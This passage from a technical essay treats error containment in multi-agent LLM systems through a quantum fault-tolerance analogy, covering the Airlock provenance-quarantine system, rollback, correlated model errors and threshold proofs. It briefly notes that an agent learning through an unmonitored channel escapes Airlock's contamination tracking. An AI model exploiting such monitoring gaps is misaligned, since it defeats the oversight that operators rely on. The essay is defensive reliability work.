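- For δ, He followed 98,768 web addresses through 600 research runs and compared how often the agent used those that arrived early and those that arrived when the context was already full. Two other methods gave values of about 0.40.
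- For μ, He used 1,012 multi-agent runs with labelled failures and compared the rate of misdirected work with the number of handoffs. About one set of instructions in 16 went wrong.

The 54% is therefore a rough figure. C counts a useless result that the agent rightly ignored as a loss, and the estimate of μ treats every misunderstood instruction as a total loss, so both exaggerate the loss from adding a second tier. C also describes how one agent treats a search result, not how an orchestrator treats a subagent's report. C and δ come from one research agent design, and the estimate of μ depends almost entirely on one framework, Magentic. The labelled runs used five models, but He reports them by framework, so they don't show whether stronger models lose less.

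A second tier can still be worth its cost in large tasks. An agent rereads its context at every step, and in He's data the cost of a session grew roughly as N^1.39. Two tiers can therefore process more findings than one agent for the same money, and they deliver more in total above about 400 findings. Most real tasks are much smaller. Across 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions, the median number of tool results per session was 22 for Claude Code and 40 for Codex, and only 7.8% of sessions used a subagent.

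### Tracing an error and cutting it off

Limits on contexts and permissions apply before anyone knows of an error. Once someone finds an error, the system has to stop the work that depends on it. Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to do this. EdgeCitadel runs on each computer between the agents and their messages, files and devices, and records what every agent reads, writes and does. Airlock combines these records into a provenance graph.

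After an alert, Airlock starts from the faulty output and follows the graph forward. A task is contaminated if it read contaminated material, but not if it read an earlier, sound version of the same file. Airlock then finds the contaminated tasks that are still running and the actions they could take next. It can respond in two ways.

Full quarantine pauses every contaminated task and holds back its outputs. The minimum cut aims to stop less healthy work. It models running tasks and possible actions as a network, in which switches can pause a task, hold a message or withdraw a permission. For each switch a, c(a) estimates the healthy work it would stop. Airlock chooses the set of switches with the lowest total c(a) among those that block every path from a contaminated task to a protected action. For example, if a contaminated assistant both answers questions and controls a lamp, pausing it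 would stop both activities, while withdrawing its permission to use the lamp would stop only the lamp control.

The cut must also take effect in time. Airlock allows 50 milliseconds for planning and normally 400 for a command to reach another computer, so it doesn't rely on a switch to stop an action due in 300 milliseconds. If time is short, it first blocks more than it needs to, waits until every computer has confirmed the commands and sent its records, and then removes the unnecessary blocks.

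Zhan and colleagues compared several responses to an error in a small smart-home system. A planner gave an assistant a device schedule with one wrong entry. The assistant answered questions and controlled a desk lamp, while a separate automation agent ran two other devices without reading the schedule. An alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. The table shows the results after the alert, averaged over five runs.

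| Response | Bad lamp commands | Contaminated answers | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty output at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source did not help because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent, which was not at fault. The minimum cut let the assistant keep giving wrong answers because the researchers had classed only device commands as protected. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the source worked best. It kept all 45 answers correct, compared with an average of nine for each of Airlock's methods.

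Stopping the whole team did as well as quarantine in this test, but only because the error had stayed within the team. In a larger set of workflows, stopping the team prevented all further harm in 15 of 54 runs, while both of Airlock's methods did so in all 54. Quarantine preserved a median of 83% of the healthy work at risk, and the minimum cut preserved all of it.

These comparisons used scripted workers instead of language models so that every response faced the same fault. The researchers also ran a four-room version with Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, including some of the strongest public models of late 2026. They corrupted a calendar booking, and the model that read it accepted it every time. Without containment, the models other than Qwen took 75 wrong actions after the alert in 20 runs. With either of Airlock's methods, no model took any. When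 the error began with the main planner, quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the minimum cut let the assistant answer five of them correctly.

These results assume that an alert has identified the faulty output. If the alert reports only a symptom, Airlock has to search backwards for the cause. In 36 such tests, Airlock ranked the symptom first and the true origin second. Acting on the first candidate prevented further harm in 27 tests but failed in all nine where the origin had also fed other branches.

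Airlock also depends on all reads and actions passing through its recording software. An agent that learns something through an unmonitored channel looks uncontaminated. The records must also reach the central computer quickly. With 63 agents, some arrived almost two minutes late, and only one of 22 runs avoided further harm.

Like correlated decoding, Airlock relies on knowing the routes along which errors can travel. A circuit determines what a gate does with a wrong input, but a record of what an agent read doesn't show whether the agent used it. In a trial with Codex, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity, three pieces of outdated text led Airlock to mark 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as contaminated. It also kept treating an agent as contaminated when that agent read the bad text to repair it.

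### Undoing what has already happened

Airlock can't undo an action. In the smart-home test, the assistant had typically sent seven bad lamp commands before the alert arrived. Recovering from such actions requires a way to restore the earlier state or compensate for the change.

An agent's context is easy to restore because it is only text. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always cut the context back to an earlier point but can reverse only some changes to the outside world. If a system returns to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, without also restoring the outside world, it may repeat actions it has already taken. Some of these, such as paying an invoice, do harm when repeated. Zhan and colleagues tested this with LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. Returning to a checkpoint from before the fault prevented further harm in all 18 runs with false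 content, but LangGraph then reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions.

If a rollback restores the files but leaves the agent's context unchanged, the agent may still believe that a deleted file exists. If it erases the whole context, the agent may make the same mistake again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore treats what an agent should remember after a rollback as a separate problem from where it should resume.

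A compensating action makes up for an earlier action instead of erasing it. Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel, but the conference moves. The agent cancels the bookings in reverse order, starting with the hotel, because a later step may depend on an earlier one. The traveller may still owe a cancellation fee. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that recover this way. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step before the work begins, and STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions that a separate agent can reverse. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the recovery steps, so they can also contain mistakes.

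*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have a complete record of that state, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. An email to a customer fails the third requirement as soon as the customer reads it. The agent can send a correction, but restoring a backup won't change what the customer has already read.

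Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 that do more than read, they placed 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter.

Restoring data perfectly can still do harm if other people have worked on it in the meantime. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved file removed the agent's edit but also erased a colleague's later changes. Merging the versions saved both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that shared memory makes recovery harder for a similar reason.

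A system can instead hold any action it can't undo until the action has been checked. *Cordon* (2026) describes software that prepares external actions but releases them only after checking the whole task, including where the data came from and whether the agent had the authority to act. This resembles testing a magic state before it interacts with the data qubits. Waiting works for a payment that can be delayed ten minutes, but not when an agent needs a customer's reply to continue.

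*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. The paper recommends linking every external action to the records that justified it, so that someone who discovers a false record can find which payments or messages need attention.

### What isolation hides

A common objection is that isolation removes the information an agent needs to notice a mistake. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued this in 2025. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a session in which Yan compared dividing a task among agents to a game of telephone, where critical information gets lost. Yan's remedy, according to *Cognition / Devin*, is to share the full record of an agent's work instead of single messages.

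The objection is right about summaries. Estimates by He suggest that they lose a lot, and the inspectors in Bu and colleagues' pipeline were of little use when they couldn't see the original problem. But a designer can also share only part of the full record. That record contains original evidence, decisions that the whole team must follow, and conclusions that may be wrong, and these affect a reader differently. Every agent has to know which date format the team uses, for example. But once Bu and colleagues' agents could see the original problem, reading earlier agents' output as well did not help them. It therefore seems better to give each agent the original evidence and withhold other agents' unverified conclusions than to share only summaries or share everything. However, the designer has to know in advance which evidence will matter.

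Ten months after Yan's argument, Cognition changed its position and wrote that a narrower kind of multi-agent system works, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. One of its examples is a reviewer that starts with a clean context. According to gu-log, a blog that summarizes the post, this reviewer finds about two bugs per proposed code change, about 58% of them severe. These figures come from the company that sells the product, and they don't include how many bugs a reviewer with the full history would have found. Even so, they show that an agent can catch serious mistakes without having followed the work, at least in coding, where the reviewer can read the finished code.

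A system can isolate subagents without losing the details of their work. Claude Code stores each subagent's full transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default, and the main agent can resume most subagents with their history intact. The main agent can therefore keep intermediate steps out of its own context and still ask a subagent how it reached a doubtful conclusion.

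## Which conditions of the fault-tolerance proof agent systems meet

Several of these designs have counterparts in fault-tolerant circuits. A clean context resembles a fresh ancilla, and a provenance graph provides some of the information in a circuit diagram. But redundancy can make a circuit as reliable as desired only if the conditions of the threshold theorem hold, and agent systems meet some of these conditions much better than others.

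### Copies of the same data

A code can repair a damaged qubit because the qubits in a block jointly store the encoded data. Subagents, however, usually do different parts of a task. If three subagents each read one contract and one reports the wrong expiry date, the other two reports can't be used to recover the right date. He models teams in the same way, giving each subagent a different finding, so a finding that one summary omits is lost.

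Some tasks have a little built-in redundancy. Suppose three subagents report the sales of a company's three divisions as 40, 35 and 25 million, and a fourth reports the company's total as 100 million. If one report is missing, the system can calculate it from the others. If one is wrong, the system can detect that the numbers don't add up, but not which one is wrong. The four numbers form a code of distance 2. In general, a code of distance d can fill in d − 1 missing values but correct only half as many wrong ones, rounded down, so an agent that returns no answer does less harm than one that guesses.

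A designer can also give the same subtask to several agents. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this and completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle without an error. For each move, the system asked gpt-4.1-mini repeatedly, threw away overlong or malformed answers, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other.

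Suppose each answer is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. The wrong answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1%. Without voting, there would be about a thousand errors. The method requires steps small enough that different agents will give identical answers, and mistakes that are independent between agents. A few moves took many more votes than the rest, which suggests the model tended to repeat the same mistake on them.

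### How often models make the same mistake

Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and so do language models. A common measure is the effective number of independent answers,

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between the errors in two of them. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. However many answers one adds, the result stays below 1/ρ.

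In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all have much stronger successors. Some of the shared errors may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

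Other tasks produced higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models gave trading signals for stocks. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time, by the formula von Neumann used for three copies, 3p² − 2p³. The majority was actually right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model.

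*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares rough numerical estimates from 15 small models, both between models and between repeated answers from the same model, to show what happens when agents share one base model.

| Answers compared | Number of answers | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
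| Trading signals, *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Estimates from different small models | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Estimates from one small model | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth little more than one. Averaging or voting removes the random variation between these answers, which is close to independent, but leaves the model's typical error on each question. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the accuracy of a vote among one model's answers converges to the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. If that share is 80%, a vote among a thousand agents will still be wrong on about a fifth of the questions.

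A shared prompt can link errors too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a link between one model's errors on different questions when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. There was no detectable link when the model drew each answer independently.

Different models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Multiple-choice questions offer few wrong options, so some agreement is due to chance. In a small test that accounts for this, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong,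 they chose the same wrong option 67% to 71% of the time, compared with 31% to 38% expected by chance.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each accepts it. If these are 10% and 5%, independent checkers would both accept 0.5% of false claims. With ρ = 0.36 the figure is 2.9%, and with ρ = 0.26 it is 2.2%. These are the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found within and between model families when they read the models' judgements from their internal activations. In their data, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims and pairs from the same family 9.8%. With a second way of reading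 the activations, the different families did slightly worse. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family. The 15 models had openly available weights and up to 405 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial model.

Designers can do somewhat better by choosing models that behave differently from each other. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the answers of 38 models in pairs by measuring how well they compressed together, since texts with a similar structure compress better. They then selected groups of five models with the most dissimilar answers. Under majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

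Correlations between pairs of models still understate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. A few of these cases could be mistakes in the answer key. If the shared failures are real, they are far outside the noise that the threshold proofs allow. The proofs require the probability that all 67 models fail to be at most p⁶⁷, so p would have to be at least about 96%. Stronger models have appeared since, but better scores alone would not make their remaining errors independent.

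### Checks that need no answer key

A compiler can detect some errors in a program without having the correct program for comparison, roughly as a syndrome reveals errors in encoded data. For example, it can reject a program that adds a date to a name. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Neither tool relies on a language model's judgement, so a misconception shared by many models cannot change the result of the check.

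Their guarantees are narrow, however. A proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what the user intended. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and if the same agent writes a program and its tests, one misunderstanding can end up in both.

Consistency checks also work on some factual claims. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of statements with exactly one true member, such as "the bridge opened before 1900" and "the bridge opened in 1900 or later". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and we can tell this without knowing the date. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' written answers shared, depending on the test. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. The check cannot detect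 these errors because the answers are consistent, just as a syndrome cannot reveal an error that turns one valid encoded state into another.

Many tasks lack even this. Only a person or another model can judge whether a summary is fair or a plan is sensible, and a second model may well make the same mistake as the first.

### Known paths

A log can show which agent read what, but agent systems have no equivalent of the rule for calculating how a quantum gate changes an error. Gong and colleagues could measure how often a draft displaced correct answers, but could not predict the outcome for a particular message. A provenance graph can therefore only list outputs that may be wrong, while a quantum decoder can calculate the pattern of errors each possible fault would leave.

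### Fresh, tested parts

Agent systems easily meet the need for fresh parts, because a new agent can start with an empty context. But it has the same weights as the agent it replaces, and often the same standing instructions, so replacing an agent removes only the errors it picked up during the task.

Testing an agent in advance is harder than testing a magic state, because an agent has to produce something new each time, while a magic state is always meant to be the same. If an agent answers 100 test questions without a mistake, its error rate on similar questions could still be as high as 3%, and real tasks may differ from the test questions more than the designer hopes. A system can instead test each output before using it, but then it needs one of the checks described above.

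### A threshold for agents that are never wrong

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, prove threshold results for a restricted kind of agent system. They adapt the theory of low-density parity-check codes, in which each check covers only a few bits. Their model splits a task into many true-or-false claims, such as "this step of the proof is valid". One agent judges each claim, and verifiers check small groups of claims. An agent or verifier may return nothing, and a message may get lost, but no verdict or result is ever wrong.

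In one example, a four-step proof has a mistake in step 3. The agents for steps 1 and 2 report that their steps are valid, and the other two agents give no verdict. A verifier that covers steps 1 and 4 passes them, so step 4 must be valid. Another verifier finds a fault in steps 1 to 3, and since the first two are valid, the mistake must be in step 3. If a group passes, every step in it is valid, but if it fails, the bad step can be identified only when all the others in the group are known to be valid.

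The simplest version of the theory comes directly from coding. Let each claim belong to three checks and each check cover six claims, reporting whether an odd or even number of them are true. A fraction ε of the agents give no verdict at first, while verifiers and messages never fail. If x is the fraction of messages from claims to checks that are still unresolved, the next round gives

x′ = ε·[1 − (1 − x)⁵]².

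A check can settle a claim only if it has values for its other five claims, which happens with probability (1 − x)⁵. A claim's message to one check stays unresolved if the claim's agent gave no verdict and neither of the claim's other two checks can settle it. If ε is below about 43%, repeated rounds reduce x to zero. At 45%, the process stalls with nearly a third of the claims unresolved.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that a more general recursion predicts the share of claims left unresolved in large networks with many kinds of verifier. They also show that the three kinds of failure cannot be combined into a single noise rate. In one calculation, 40% of agents gave no verdict. Losing 10% of the messages as well left 33% of the claims unresolved, while having 10% of the verifiers give no result instead left 15% unresolved.

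The proof requires failures to be independent, and explicitly excludes two agents with the same base model failing on the same claim. It also requires a sparse network with few short loops, but teams in which every agent reads every other agent have many. In simulations, many short loops raised the unresolved share to as much as 4.7 times the predicted value. The simulations confirmed the mathematics but involved no language models. The theory fits formal proof checking best, because a proof checker gives either a sound verdict or none. The theory does not cover the confident false statements that cause most of the trouble between agents.

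### Models that tolerate faulty hardware

*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) studies faults inside a single model. Chips use less energy at lower voltages but make more arithmetic errors. McCourt and colleagues simulated a chip that detects such errors and drops the affected block of four products from a matrix multiplication. They trained thousands of models, ranging from 8 million to 930 million parameters, with this fault occurring at random with probability p.

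The prediction error of an ordinary model falls towards a floor as a power of its size N, which gives a straight line on logarithmic scales. For models trained with faults, McCourt and colleagues had to add a curved term. Apart from a part that depends on the amount of training data, their scaling law is

L = E + e^(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²), with n = ln(N/N₀),

where L is the prediction error, E is the floor and N₀ is a reference size of 40 million parameters. Without faults α₂ is zero. With faults α₁ is smaller, which slows the improvement, but α₂ is positive, so the improvement speeds up as models grow.

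McCourt and colleagues measure the effect of faults by calculating η, the size of a fault-free model that performs as well as the faulty one. Dividing η by the faulty model's size, N, gives its useful share. This share falls as models grow, then rises beyond a critical size. It would be expected to keep falling if repeated calculations were the only protection against faults, so the researchers suspect that the models learn more efficient codes. They also conjecture that below some fault rate the useful share never drops to zero, however large the model. Their largest models had about a billion parameters, too few to test this. Models trained without faults deteriorated quickly on the same simulated hardware.

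This kind of tolerance does not protect an agent from a false message. Training teaches the model to produce nearly the same output when a product is dropped from the calculation. With a false message, the error is in the input and the hardware may work perfectly, so a model that tolerates hardware faults would only process the message more reliably. The simulated faults were also independent and changed with every text, whereas all copies of a model share the same misconceptions.

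### Using the analogy

Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, proposed building error correction into agent systems, with quantum computing as one model, and identified obtaining agents with uncorrelated errors as a key open problem. But some of the theory is useful even without such agents. Circuit designers look for any single fault that can ruin the result. An agent designer can do the same by planting a false statement in each agent, memory entry and tool in turn, and checking whether anything stops it before the final action. In the theory, a missing answer is also preferable to a wrong one, and both formal papers rely on turning wrong answers into missing ones. A designer can encourage this by letting agents abstain and rejecting output that fails a test.

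Treating the analogy as a guarantee is dangerous, though, because reviewers may miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss 5% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, about 2.2% of errors get past both, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent. Adding more reviewers who tend to miss the same errors would help little.

Following the analogy too closely can also lead designers to isolate agents too much. A quantum circuit can keep the qubits of a block apart during a gate without losing data, but agents lose information with every extra tier of summaries. An agent can also recognize a false message and correct it, which an ordinary gate can't do. The theory also assumes that the intended circuit is the right one. If an orchestrator misunderstands the user, the agents may carry out the wrong task perfectly and pass every consistency check.

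I am inclined to trust the analogy for deciding where to put checks and barriers, but not for predicting how reliable the finished system will be.

To assess reliability, a designer has to measure joint failures directly. Chen grades the models on the same questions and counts those that every model fails. With 17 such failures in 330 problems, the true rate is probably between 3.0% and 8.1%. Even at the low end, no voting or selection scheme that returns one of those models' answers could be expected to exceed 97% accuracy on similar problems.
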